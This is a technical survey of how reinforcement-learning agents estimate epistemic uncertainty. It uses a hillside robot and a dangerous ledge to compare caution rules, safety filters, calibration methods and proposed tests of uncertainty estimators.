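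To limit the chance of a false alarm in each run, the builder can record 99 normal runs at one noise level and use the highest score from any of them as the threshold. The next normal run has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it if conditions haven't changed. This is a simple form of *conformal* calibration, which *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) combines with a learned model of the agent's movements. The 1% limit doesn't apply to missed dangers.

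Nasvytis and colleagues set a per-run threshold for CUSUM, a running total of how far each score exceeds the normal average. In use, the total resets to zero whenever it would become negative. Their printed procedure for setting the threshold omits this reset, so the totals come out lower and the threshold may be too low for the intended 1% false-alarm rate. A builder should apply the same reset rule when setting the threshold and when running the detector.

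Neither of the 2026 studies calibrated a detector at one noise level and tested it at another, so builders have to run that test themselves. For each noise level, they should record the detector's threshold and the share of planted dangers it catches. In the example, when the detector raises no alarm, the odds of danger fall by a factor of more than 250 in calm weather but by only 8% in strong wind, so in strong wind the robot should be almost as cautious as if it had no detector.

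## Turn the estimate into caution

An agent's estimate of its ignorance affects safety only through the rule the agent applies to it. Builders mostly use five rules, and each lets the agent take a dangerous action once the estimate is low enough.

### Five rules on one ledge

Suppose the long route is worth 8 points and the robot's estimate of this is reliable. Based on its records, the robot estimates that the ledge is worth 10 points, but it hasn't fallen yet, so the records don't reflect the danger. A fall loses the robot 500 points and happens on 1% of crossings, so the ledge's true value is 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 5 points.

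With an uncertainty penalty, the robot gives each action the score

score = V − λu,

where V is the estimated value, u is the estimated epistemic uncertainty in points, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 2 and u = 1.5, the ledge scores 7 and the robot refuses it. If u falls to 0.6, the ledge scores 8.8 and the robot takes it. The decision flips at u = 1, which is the ledge's apparent lead of 2 points divided by λ. A drop of a third in the estimate is therefore enough to send the robot onto a route worth 3 points less than the one it gave up.

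The other rules fail on the same numbers. The table assumes that the predictions of the ledge's value are normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation u.

| Rule | What the agent computes | u = 1.5 | u = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | V − 2u | 7.0, refuses | 8.8, takes it |
| Lowest value among ten networks | On average, V − 1.54u | 7.7, refuses | 9.1, takes it |
| Worst case over the most plausible 95% of models | V − 1.96u | 7.1, refuses | 8.8, takes it |
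| Veto | Refuse if u is above 1 | Refuses | Takes it |
| Handover | Call a human or a safe policy if u is above 1 | Hands over | Takes it |

The lowest-value rule deducts more when the builder trains more networks. With five, the average deduction is 1.16u, so the ledge scores 8.3 at u = 1.5 and the robot takes it even before the estimate falls. The builder would need about 27 networks to match λ = 2.

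An uncertainty of 0.6 points would be reasonable only after many safe crossings. If the robot starts by treating every fall rate as equally likely, the standard deviation of the ledge's value is 9.4 points after 50 safe crossings and doesn't reach 0.6 until about 830. If the log shows only two crossings, the estimate is wrong, and none of the five rules will correct it.

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn from a fixed dataset. They object that the lowest-value rule needs many networks, often mixes noise with ignorance, and treats each action separately. Suppose one network predicts a value of 10 for the left path and 0 for the right, and another predicts the reverse. A policy that picks each path half the time is worth 5 according to either network. Taking the lowest value for each path separately gives 0, although neither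 network predicts that both paths are worthless. Chenreddy and Delage instead define a set of plausible values for all the actions together and take the worst case over that set. If the set contains only the two networks' predictions and mixtures of them, the worst case for this policy is 5.

They also warn that, as with evidential networks, training can remove the caution altogether by shrinking the plausible values to a single point, unless something prevents it.

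### Early tests in two games

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a limited number of game layouts and tested them on new ones. In the simpler game, the agent had to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid without stepping on a lava square. A single deep Q-network walked into the lava on new layouts even after training on 1,000 others.

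They tried averaging the value estimates of nine networks. They also tried adding a *blocker*, a classifier trained on past steps to predict whether an action would lead straight into the lava. If the blocker rejected the agent's preferred action, it checked the agent's next choice, and the run ended if it rejected every action. Both changes cut catastrophes significantly.

Similar methods made no significant difference in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. Five agents that voted or averaged their policies fell into the lava about as often as one agent. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the delay between the wrong choice and the fall explains this. On the grid, the agent reaches the lava one step after the wrong choice, but in CoinRun it jumps and lands in the lava several steps later.

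The disagreement among the five agents still helped predict catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues combined the average and standard deviation of the agents' value estimates into an alarm score, then tested it on 1,000 new levels. For agents trained on ten levels, including the standard deviation made it easier to predict a catastrophe on the next step. It helped less for predicting a catastrophe within ten steps, or when the agents had trained on more levels.

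A warning one step ahead is usually too late in this game, because an agent in mid-air can no longer avoid the lava. A human would have to take over before the jump, but the predictions were weaker that far ahead. The experiments also provide little evidence about uncertainty penalties, because the ensembles chose actions by voting or averaging and deducted nothing for disagreement.

### Certainty about dynamics is not certainty about values

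Later work tested such penalties and found that an agent can remain badly overconfident even when the penalty vanishes for a good reason. Many agents that learn from fixed data first build a model of the environment's *dynamics*, or how each action changes the state, and then practise inside it. Because the model's errors accumulate, builders stop each practice run after a few steps. They also subtract a penalty wherever an ensemble of dynamics models disagrees.

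In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. This removed all uncertainty about the dynamics, so all penalties of this kind fell to zero. The agents failed completely on most of the tasks, although according to the standard theory they should have done better.

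The cause is that agents update each value from their own estimate for the next state:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′),

where Q is the value estimate, r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. Some states can appear only at the very end of a practice run. The agent uses their values as targets but never practises an action from them, so nothing corrects those values. Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states.

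Suppose practice runs last five steps and the robot needs all five to reach the far end of the ledge. If its network happens to estimate that spot's value at 100, and γ = 0.9, the value passed back to the start of the run is 0.9⁵ × 100 ≈ 59, ignoring rewards along the way. The robot then prefers this start to a route worth 8. Because it always looks for the highest estimate, it heads for the places where the errors are largest, and further training spreads those errors to other states.

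In a simulated walking task, the value estimates grew exponentially. Only rewards of around 100 million per step would have justified them, but the rewards in the practice data stayed below 10. In a small test environment, Sims and colleagues solved the problem by correcting only the values of the edge-of-reach states. Their method, RAVL, applies pessimism to values instead of dynamics, and it still worked when the dynamics model was perfect.

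They conclude that the earlier penalties had mostly been limiting these value errors by accident. The hillside robot could lose this accidental protection. After thousands of gusts, it might know exactly how wind moves it, which would justify a lower penalty on dynamics, but it would still have no sound estimate of the ledge's value. The builder therefore needs a separate estimate of uncertainty about values.

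### Too much pessimism in a noisy task

Disagreement among value networks can provide that estimate, but may do so poorly where outcomes are very random. In *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) trained controllers to decide how long buses should wait at stops, with random passenger arrivals and travel speeds. One variant, labelled "Epistemic-Only", based its caution on disagreement among ten value networks. When choosing an action, it subtracted two standard deviations of their estimates from the average estimate.

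The Epistemic-Only variant was the least stable. Its reward averaged about −926,000 over the last 100 training episodes, compared with −504,000 for a simpler control with two critics and −435,000 for the full method, which had ten critics and added a bonus based on the size of the network weights. The Epistemic-Only variant's value estimates fell below −1 million, so it was extremely pessimistic rather than reckless.

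Zhang and colleagues caution that "Epistemic-Only" names a group of settings, not a kind of uncertainty they identified statistically, and that the failure doesn't prove that disagreement among critics tracks environmental noise. The average comes from only three training runs, one of which did far worse than the other two.

Another of their experiments makes the cause even less clear. They fixed a fault in how training adjusted the policy, then added the weight bonus to a recipe very similar to Epistemic-Only. If the missing bonus had caused the instability, adding it should have helped, but reward fell in all three runs, by about 262,000 on average.

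They have firmer evidence about the lowest-value rule. In a matched test, they changed the training targets from the lowest of ten critics' values to the average. Reward late in training rose by about 24,000, and the average error in the value estimates went from −673 to +16. The lowest value equals the average minus some deduction, so an agent that uses it in training targets makes a deduction at every step. With γ = 0.99, a constant deduction of 1 point per step can lower a value by up to 99 points.

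Repeated deductions can push a robot towards danger. Zhang and colleagues show that adding or subtracting a constant amount per step can change which action looks best, if one action leads to more steps than the other. Suppose noise raises the robot's uncertainty estimate, which deducts 0.2 points per step, and the long route takes 40 steps while the ledge takes 10. Ignoring discounting, the long route's value falls from 8 to 0. Even if the robot correctly values the ledge at 5, that value falls only to 3, so the robot takes the ledge. A builder can avoid this by applying the penalty once, when the agent compares whole routes, instead of at every training step.

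### A pessimist with a mentor

The rules so far depend on an ensemble in which perhaps no member expects any harm. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent whose beliefs always include a model in which the untried action is disastrous. The agent starts with a prior over a countable set of world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it collects the most probable models until they cover more than a share β of its belief. If M is this collection, the agent follows the policy

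π = argmax over π of (the minimum over ν in M of V(π, ν)),

where V(π, ν) is the value of policy π if model ν is true. In other words, it chooses the policy with the best worst case.

The agent can also hand control to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. To decide, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It hands over control if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

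For any event that hasn't happened yet, the safety proof uses an imagined world that is identical to the real one until the event first occurs, after which the reward is always zero. For the hillside robot, the event could be its first step onto the ledge. Before that step, both worlds give the same probability to everything the robot sees, so data about wind or the rest of the slope can't make the imagined world less likely relative to the real one. As long as M contains the imagined world, stepping onto the ledge has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or calls the mentor.

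An agent built this way is immune to the error that noise causes in a state-only estimator or a mean-field network, because its caution about the ledge can't wear off through experience elsewhere. Cohen and Hutter prove that it will never be the one to cause the event for the first time, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior probability of the imagined world. If w is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999. With β = 0.95, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. They also prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of calling the mentor tends to zero.

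These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent's models of the world must include the real one, and its models of the mentor must include the mentor's actual policy. Real rewards must stay above some positive minimum. The agent's world models must also include the imagined world for each event the designers want to prevent. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by covering only events that a program can recognise within a given limit on time and memory. Designers need to know roughly how hard an event is to recognise, but they don't have to describe it.

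The agent can be computed only with very simple sets of models, and the performance results give no time limit. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) calls the agent "definitely not tractable" and questions how useful it would be if it were pessimistic enough to be safe. Rohin Shah comments on the post that such an agent might always defer to its mentor.

The guarantee also covers only unprecedented events. Once the mentor has led the robot across the ledge, stepping onto it is no longer unprecedented. A later fall would be, but it would depend on both the wind and the robot's action. The theorem can cover "taking an action that will probably end in a fall" as a separate event, but michaelcohen points out that this event may be harder to recognise than the fall itself, so it may lie outside the limit.

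### Caution that an agent learns

*Learning to Be Cautious* takes a similar approach in practice, using an ensemble of neural networks instead of the countable set of models. In its main task, an agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 point for naming it correctly and 0 for a wrong answer. The agent can also ask for help, which always earns 0.25 points. The experimenters trained 2,000 networks to predict these rewards. Their algorithm repeatedly draws N networks at random, finds the k that give the current policy the lowest value, and improves the policy against the average of those k.

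With k = 1 and N = 20, the agent asked for help on 89% of clothing images and 68% of letters, neither of which it had trained on, but on less than 2% of familiar digits. An agent that relied on one network asked on less than 2% of clothing images. The cautious agent asked about unfamiliar images without being told that asking was safe, because its networks had all learned that asking earned a constant reward but disagreed about the rewards for other actions.

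The 89% figure comes from optimising the policy for one image at a time. When the algorithm optimised the policy for all the clothing images together, the policy asked for help on only 29% of them at the same setting, because the algorithm picked the networks that were worst on average over the whole set. A builder should therefore find the worst case separately for each decision.

In a driving game, the agent was trained with obstacles only beside the road. When obstacles appeared on the road, the more cautious versions drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, because some networks had generalized the penalty for roadside collisions to the road. An ensemble trained without any collisions would have had no penalty to generalize. The algorithm also requires an exact model of how actions change the state, and it stores its policy as a table, so it isn't ready for a robot on a windy hillside.

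Safety filters can handle larger systems whose dynamics the agent has to learn. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter entirely inside a learned dynamics model. The filter earns 1 point for every step on which the simulated robot stays out of forbidden states and the model's epistemic uncertainty stays below a threshold. If either condition fails, the filter receives a large penalty and the run ends. It therefore learns to reject actions that would lead to a failure many steps later, which the blocker on the grid couldn't do. During real operation, it replaces a rejected action with the nearest permitted one.

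The method was tested on a cart that had to balance a pole while moving to a goal, and on a simulated walker with 17 numbers in its state. Averaged over ten runs, the method caused at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the three comparison methods. On the cart task, no run had more than one failure.

As training goes on, each new version of the filter permits more, because new data enlarge the region where the model is certain. Eisele and colleagues state that safety in the model carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate throughout that region. If noise lowers the estimate for the ledge without any new crossings, the ledge becomes part of the "certain" region, and the filter may start to permit crossing it.

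### Protect the rule from a bad estimate

A builder can keep any of these rules and add a floor below which the uncertainty can't fall. If a fall costs L points and the robot has completed n tries of the action without falling, the rule can use

u′ = max(u, L/(n + 2)).

After more than a few tries, the floor is close to the correct standard deviation for a robot that began by treating every fall rate as equally likely. With L = 500 and 50 safe tries, the floor is 9.6 points. The ledge then scores 10 − 2 × 9.6 = −9.2, even if the ensemble's uncertainty estimate is zero. Noise can't lower the floor unless the robot tries the ledge. If the danger comes from a sequence of actions, n should count completed sequences.

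The agent also needs a separate penalty for the risk of a bad outcome, because a penalty for ignorance should disappear once the agent knows an action well, even if the action is dangerous. Suppose arriving by the ledge earns 14 points instead of 10, and the robot knows for certain that it falls on 1% of crossings. The ledge is then worth 9 points with no epistemic uncertainty, so the robot prefers the ledge to the long route. A designer who won't accept that risk has to penalize falling separately.

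Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, give a simple version in their method, CARL. The agent scores a planned series of actions A as

R(A) − λg(A),

where R is the predicted reward and g is the predicted probability of catastrophe, added up over the steps. It learns to predict catastrophes in practice environments where they do no harm, then adapts to a new environment where they do. In four simulated tasks, including driving an unfamiliar car and balancing a longer pole, CARL earned more reward with fewer catastrophes than the methods it was compared with.

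Another version of CARL needs no examples labelled as catastrophes, because it scores a plan by the average of the worst half of its predicted outcomes. If the model predicts the 1% risk on the original ledge, falls make up 2% of the worst half, so the ledge scores 0 points instead of 5. If none of the predicted outcomes is a fall, the score stays at 10. The prediction of harm should therefore come from a source that keeps its examples of disaster, such as a fear model with its own danger buffer, or from the upper bound on risk calculated from the number of tries. When the value estimate already includes the points lost in falls, a penalty for predicted harm counts them again, so the builder should set the size of the penalty as a deliberate extra weight on harm.

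Thresholds should differ between actions too. If an action seems better than the safe one by D points, and harm loses L points, the action is worth taking only when the probability of harm is below D/L. For the ledge, the limit is 2/500, or 0.4%, and it takes 747 safe tries to show with 95% confidence that the risk is lower. For a muddy shortcut with the same apparent lead, where getting stuck loses 5 points, the limit is 40%, and five safe tries are enough. A single threshold would either keep the robot out of the mud unnecessarily or let it onto the ledge far too early.

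Sometimes the agent should ignore the estimate and use a fallback, such as the long route or a human operator. It should do this when the noise is outside the range the builder tested, when the highest value the estimate can reach is below the threshold, when the builder has changed the networks without setting new thresholds, or when a detector for unfamiliar situations raises an alarm.

The fallback needs separate evidence that it is safe, and the agent has to switch to it in time. On the grid, an agent with no acceptable action could end the run. A robot halfway along a ledge can't do that, and stopping in a gust may be as dangerous as going on. The robot should therefore check the whole crossing before it steps onto the ledge, while it can still turn back. If a human is to take over, they have to be ready by then.

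### The price of excess caution

These precautions make the agent refuse some actions that would have been safe. In Kenton and colleagues' grid game, the agent with a blocker had fewer catastrophes than the plain agent, but it solved fewer new layouts when both had trained on more than 100 layouts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that false alarms may have ended some runs early. In Eisele and colleagues' tests, a comparison method with no safety mechanism consistently earned higher returns than the filtered agent.

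On the hillside, the robot loses 2 points each time it refuses a safe ledge, or 2,000 points over 1,000 trips. If the ledge has a 1% risk, 1,000 crossings score 3,000 points less than the long route on average and include about ten falls. To maximize its average score, the robot should cross whenever it estimates a less than 40% chance that the ledge is the risky kind. That calculation assumes that someone can repair or replace the robot after each fall. If nobody can, the limit should be much lower.

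Excess caution also tends to last, because a robot that avoids the ledge never makes the 747 tries that could justify crossing it. The builder can gather some of the evidence in a simulator, on a low copy of the ledge, or with the robot on a safety line, but then has to show that those tries resemble the real crossing. Otherwise, the robot will keep taking the long route and losing up to 2 points a trip.

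## Test the agent with added noise and planted hazards

In a simulator, a builder can set how dangerous the ledge is and how much the robot can learn about it, then compare the robot's estimated epistemic uncertainty with the correct value. Testing the estimator alone first takes less work, because it requires only a dataset and no agent.

### Change the data and the noise separately

In a February 2026 version of their paper, De Jong and colleagues test uncertainty estimators by changing one cause at a time. To vary epistemic uncertainty, they retrain the classifier on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data. To vary the noise, they keep all the data and shuffle the labels on 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%. The epistemic estimate should rise when data are removed but not when labels are shuffled, and the aleatoric estimate should rise only when labels are shuffled. They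 call an estimate's response to the right cause *consistency* and its lack of response to the wrong one *orthogonality*.

An estimator needs to be consistent and to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If it reported total uncertainty for both, both estimates would rise with noise and with missing data, so it would be consistent without separating them. However, two accurate estimates can still be correlated, because in many datasets the ambiguous examples are also the hardest to learn.

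Nobody can observe the true uncertainties, so de Jong and colleagues use the loss of accuracy in their place. Let N be the classifier's error rate as they add noise, and D its error rate as they remove data. If a is the aleatoric estimate, e is the epistemic estimate and ρ is the correlation between two quantities, their error score is

¼ ( |ρ(a, N) − 1| + |ρ(e, D) − 1| + |ρ(a, D)| + |ρ(e, N)| ).

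A perfect method scores 0. The estimator that reports total uncertainty twice would score (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. An estimator that produced random numbers would also score 0.5, so a useful method has to score well below that.

The number of training passes can distort the test's results. When de Jong and colleagues trained on small samples for a fixed 100 passes, the network underfitted and its aleatoric estimate was too high, so they gave smaller samples proportionally more passes. The estimate then usually rose as the amount of data grew, whereas Wimmer and colleagues had mostly seen it fall. The difference in training may explain part of the disagreement.

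### Noise usually raised the estimate

They tested two ways of separating the uncertainties. The information-theoretic method uses the entropy formula, with mutual information as the epistemic estimate. The other method, *Gaussian logits*, works on the scores that a classifier computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. Each model predicts an average and a variance for every score. The software computes the variance of the predicted averages across models, draws random scores with that variance, converts them into probabilities and takes the entropy.

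With Gaussian logits, the epistemic estimate rose with noise in all 16 combinations of dataset and network type, with correlations from 0.725 to 0.997. A likely reason is that the formula gives an entropy of 1 bit when two classes have equal average scores, even if the models agree perfectly. Noisy labels pull the average scores together, so the estimate rises regardless of the models' actual epistemic uncertainty. The error score, averaged over the four datasets, was above 0.5 for every network type.

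The information-theoretic method did better, with averages between 0.363 and 0.460. The table shows the correlation between its epistemic estimate and the noise. DropConnect switches off individual weights at random, and Flipout draws the weights from learned distributions.

| Dataset | Dropout | DropConnect | Flipout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
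| Fashion-MNIST clothing images | 0.26 | 0.65 | −0.60 | 0.56 |
| Wine measurements | −0.87 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Brain recordings | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The estimate therefore rose overall in 14 cases and fell in two. On CIFAR-10, it fell only when the labels were completely random. These results suggest that the estimate can fall in extreme conditions and in a few combinations, but they don't show that noise generally makes a classifier overconfident.

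A correlation is also a poor measure of the size of a change. Suppose an estimate climbs steadily from 0.10 to 0.145 as the noise goes from 0% to 90%, then drops to 0.02 at 100%. Its correlation with the noise level is about −0.09, which is nearly a perfect result on that term of the score, even though the estimate falls by 86% in the last step. A builder should plot the estimate at every noise level as well as calculating the score.

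Requiring a cautious agent's epistemic estimate to ignore noise is also questionable. In the case with ten tries of the ledge, the correct posterior variance rose tenfold as the noise increased, so an exact Bayesian estimator would fail this part of the test. Some of the 14 rises may be correct, but only comparing them with the correct values could show which.

Averages over a dataset can also hide local failures. De Jong and colleagues made an artificial dataset of two classes that overlap more and more towards the right. A small dropout network's epistemic uncertainty should have been high beyond both ends of the data, but it was high only on the left, where there was little noise. This result comes from one toy dataset, but it is closer to the robot's problem than the averages are, because the uncertainty estimate is low in a place that is both noisy and unfamiliar.

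### Large and pretrained networks

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an ensemble of three networks trained from scratch had an error score of 0.248. Its epistemic estimate passed both requirements, with a correlation of about 0.97 with the effect of missing data and only 0.015 with noise. Its aleatoric estimate followed noise almost perfectly but failed orthogonality, because its correlation with the effect of missing data was 0.947 in absolute value. De Jong and colleagues used a single run with four noise levels to save computation. The highest level was 75%, so the test couldn't have shown a drop like the one on CIFAR-10 at 100%.

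Pretraining made the separation much worse on CIFAR-10. An ensemble of three networks that started from the same ImageNet weights and were trained further had very small epistemic estimates. Both orthogonality terms were above 0.9, and the error score was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* supports the same conclusion with label-noise experiments. It replaced between 10% and 50% of training labels with random ones, then divided the percentage change in the epistemic estimate by the percentage change in the aleatoric one. A ratio of 0 means that noise has no effect on the epistemic estimate. When the whole network was trained together using a low-rank Bayesian design, which limits how the weights can vary, the ratio's absolute value never exceeded 0.040 for mutual information or 0.047 for the paper's own measure, which adds up contributions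 from each class. Noise affected the epistemic estimate more in other designs trained the same way. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio for mutual information averaged 0.11 with a less restricted Bayesian network and 0.10 with dropout.

The ratios on CIFAR-10 were between 0.74 and 1.97 when only the last layer was Bayesian, again with the low-rank design, and the rest was a frozen pretrained network. Mutual information rose about tenfold, from 0.0045 to 0.047, once half the labels were random. The paper attributes the difference to the training method, but the frozen network also had a different design. Freezing evidently isn't the only cause, because with a less restricted Bayesian layer on a frozen network, the ratio for mutual information fell from 0.33 at 10% noise to 0.03 at 50%.

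Many robots use a pretrained vision network with a small trainable part on top. Results from networks trained from scratch may not apply to these robots, even if the formula is the same.

An earlier comparison shows how much the details of a method affect its uncertainty estimates. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) fitted networks to a wavy curve whose noise grew from left to right, then tested them beyond the right-hand end of the data. Ensembles and Flipout predicted constant noise there, although the true noise kept growing. Dropout and DropConnect overestimated epistemic uncertainty where data were plentiful. Ensembles were the best overall, and training them with β-NLL made their epistemic estimate rise more outside the data.

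In a 2022 study, Flipout produced no epistemic uncertainty in any of the examples shown of ambiguous face photographs. But in de Jong and colleagues' 2026 tests, Flipout with the information-theoretic method had the best average error score. The 2022 study used Flipout in several layers without a prior, while the 2026 study used it in one layer with a prior, and the tasks and formulas also differed. An auditor therefore learns very little about an agent's uncertainty estimate from knowing that it uses Flipout.

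### What tests on agents have measured

An agent chooses its own data, so a test on a fixed dataset covers only part of the problem. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, set four requirements for agents:

1. The epistemic estimate should fall as the agent trains longer in one environment.
2. During training, an agent that chooses actions by sampling from its epistemic uncertainty should learn faster than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty.
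3. After training, the epistemic estimate should be higher in very different environments.
4. Sampling from epistemic uncertainty should also work better in new environments.

Researchers added four kinds of uncertainty estimate to a deep Q-network and trained it on three simple control tasks, with five runs each. Only the evidential network's estimate fell during training. The estimates from dropout, the ensemble and deep kernel learning (which feeds a neural network's output into a Gaussian process) rose or didn't settle. The evidential network and deep kernel learning did well at recognising states made of pure random noise, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly.

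Dropout, the ensemble and the evidential network met both sampling requirements. Deep kernel learning couldn't be tested on them because it doesn't separate the two uncertainties. The evidential network performed best overall, which seems to contradict Shen and colleagues' criticism of evidential networks. But this version estimates how densely the training data cover a state, separately for each action, and uses that density as its amount of evidence.

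The paper specifies this amount only up to a constant factor. A density always adds up to 1, no matter how many times the agent tried the action, so a builder who copies the method should multiply the density by that number of tries.

Charpentier and colleagues added noise only after training, so their results show whether an estimate reacts to noise, but not whether training in noise lowers the estimate. They also found that altered actions were the hardest change to handle, and none of the four methods had a guarantee for this case.

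BridgeMaze, the lava crossing with a walled, an unwalled and a windy bridge, separates the two dangers more clearly. With no reward for exploring, the planner found only the route over the unwalled bridge and collected hardly any data elsewhere. When Vlastelica and colleagues rewarded epistemic uncertainty, the agent covered much more of the maze, and its estimate of that uncertainty could approach zero even on the windy bridge as it learned how the wind behaved.

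They then gave two planners the same well-trained model and ran each 50 times. A planner that considered only the average predicted cost sometimes tried the windy bridge and reached the goal in 58% of runs. Adding a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty raised this to as much as 96%, although a very large penalty made the agent move too slowly. The experiment shows the value of a separate penalty for noise. It doesn't test whether the agent is cautious about what it hasn't learned, because the agent sought out epistemic uncertainty. They also didn't vary the wind to see how the epistemic estimate changed.

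### Compare the estimate with the true error

Researchers often judge an epistemic estimate by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs or chooses examples to learn from. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared such tests with a more direct test of whether the estimate identifies inputs with high *regret*, the error beyond what the best possible predictor would make. They measured regret on images that many people had labelled, treating the spread of the labels as the true probabilities.

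Some of the 14 methods ranked near the top on one test and near the bottom on another. This makes sense because the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends only on how common an input is in each dataset, not on whether the prediction is wrong. Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which decision an estimate is meant to support. For the robot, the decision is whether to step onto the ledge, so the test has to include the error in the robot's prediction for that step.

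A single error can be misleading, however. If the ledge happens to be perfectly safe, a robot that predicts no falls is right, but after two tries it couldn't have known that. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, solve this by averaging the error over all the truths that remain plausible given the data. For squared error, the correct epistemic uncertainty is then

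variance of the plausible answers + (prediction − average plausible answer)².

Suppose every fall rate seemed equally likely before the robot's two safe tries. After those tries, the plausible rates average 25%, with a variance of 0.0375. If every ensemble member predicts a rate of zero, the correct epistemic uncertainty is 0.0375 + 0.25² = 0.1, even though the members agree completely.

To calculate the correct uncertainty, Wizgall and colleagues built 13 datasets from real inputs and artificial outcomes, with four kinds of noise and two patterns of coverage. Of the 17 methods they tested, two based on Gaussian processes came closest to the correct values. Most of the others followed the variance more closely than the full sum, so they missed errors that all their predictions shared.

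### Nobody seems to have tested the whole chain

In the suspected failure, noise or wider coverage lowers the agent's uncertainty estimate for an action even though the agent knows no more about that action, and the lower estimate leads it to take the action more often. No published experiment appears to have measured all of this at once. De Jong and colleagues varied the noise but had no agent, while Charpentier and colleagues trained agents without added noise.

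*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer. Its agent uses disagreement among value networks to discount rewards that may be misleading, and the experiments include noisy rewards. But its stated aims are to measure performance, stability and robustness to misleading rewards, not how the estimate changes for an action tried a fixed number of times.

*Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (2026) finds a similar gap in existing test suites. Some combine sensor noise, delays and hidden changes in physics, but none measures how the resulting uncertainties interact. The paper proposes a benchmark that shows the true physics to the evaluator but not the agent, so the evaluator can measure how far the agent's beliefs are from the truth at each moment.

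Suitable environments already exist. *STORI* (2025) adds several kinds of randomness to Atari games and lets the experimenter adjust their strength. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) uses a grid with hazards, random movements and noisy observations, where a longer path avoids all the random movements. In BridgeMaze, an experimenter could fix how many times the agent crosses the unwalled bridge and vary the wind on the windy bridge.

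### A proposed test with one planted hazard

The following test is a proposal, not an established benchmark, and its numbers are only a starting point. It uses the hillside values from the rules for caution: the long route is worth 8 points, arriving by the ledge earns 10, and a fall loses 500.

1. Shelter the simulated ledge from the wind, and make sure that the robot can't fall anywhere else.
2. Make the robot step onto the ledge n times from fixed positions, always safely, then block that action for the rest of training.
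3. Train the robot for 10,000 more steps under one of the five conditions below.
4. Stop the training, unblock the ledge and place the robot at 100 positions beside it. At each one, record the estimated epistemic uncertainty for stepping onto the ledge, the predicted chance of a fall and the action the robot chooses.

| Condition | What changes during the 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: still air, a narrow range of positions, no forced exploration |
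| Wind | Gusts push the robot around the slope |
| Coverage only | In still air, the experimenter places the robot at positions copied from a windy run |
| Noise only | The experimenter adds random amounts to the rewards, without moving the robot |
| Forced exploration | The robot takes a random action on 10% of steps, but never the ledge |

Wind changes both the noise and the range of positions, so the coverage-only and noise-only conditions separate its two effects. Forced exploration would normally also make the agent try the ledge more often, so blocking the ledge shows how the other random actions affect the estimate.

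The experimenter also needs to know the correct uncertainty. If every fall rate is equally likely at first, n safe tries leave a known distribution of plausible rates, with an average of 1/(n + 2). For each run, the experimenter draws the ledge's real fall rate from that distribution. The rate doesn't depend on the rest of the slope, so the correct uncertainty is the same in all five conditions, and a change in the agent's estimate between conditions is an error.

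The test should use at least three values of n. The correct standard deviation is about 97 points after two safe tries, 9.4 after 50 and 0.5 after 1,000. A robot with an uncertainty penalty of two standard deviations should refuse the ledge in the first two cases. After 1,000 safe tries, the ledge scores at least 8.5, so the robot should take it. The test needs this last case because a robot that refused everything would pass the first two.

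Several controls make the results easier to interpret:

- Keep the networks, the number of ensemble members, the penalty on large weights and the number of training passes the same in every condition.
- Test a state-only estimator too. It should fail in the wind and coverage-only conditions, and if it doesn't, the test is too weak to detect the fault.
- Calculate the uncertainty from the number of executed tries alone. If this changes between conditions, the robot has made extra tries.
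- After each run, replace the estimate with its baseline value and let the robot choose again. If it still takes the ledge more often than in the baseline, the lower estimate isn't the only cause.

### How many runs, and what counts as a pass

Each run in a changed condition should have a matching baseline run with the same starting weights and the same fall rate. Suppose the ratio of the changed run's estimate to the baseline's typically varies by about 40% from pair to pair. With five pairs, a 95% confidence interval around a ratio of 1 would run from about 0.61 to 1.64, so the test could easily miss a one-third drop in the estimate. With 60 pairs, the interval would narrow to about 0.90 to 1.11.

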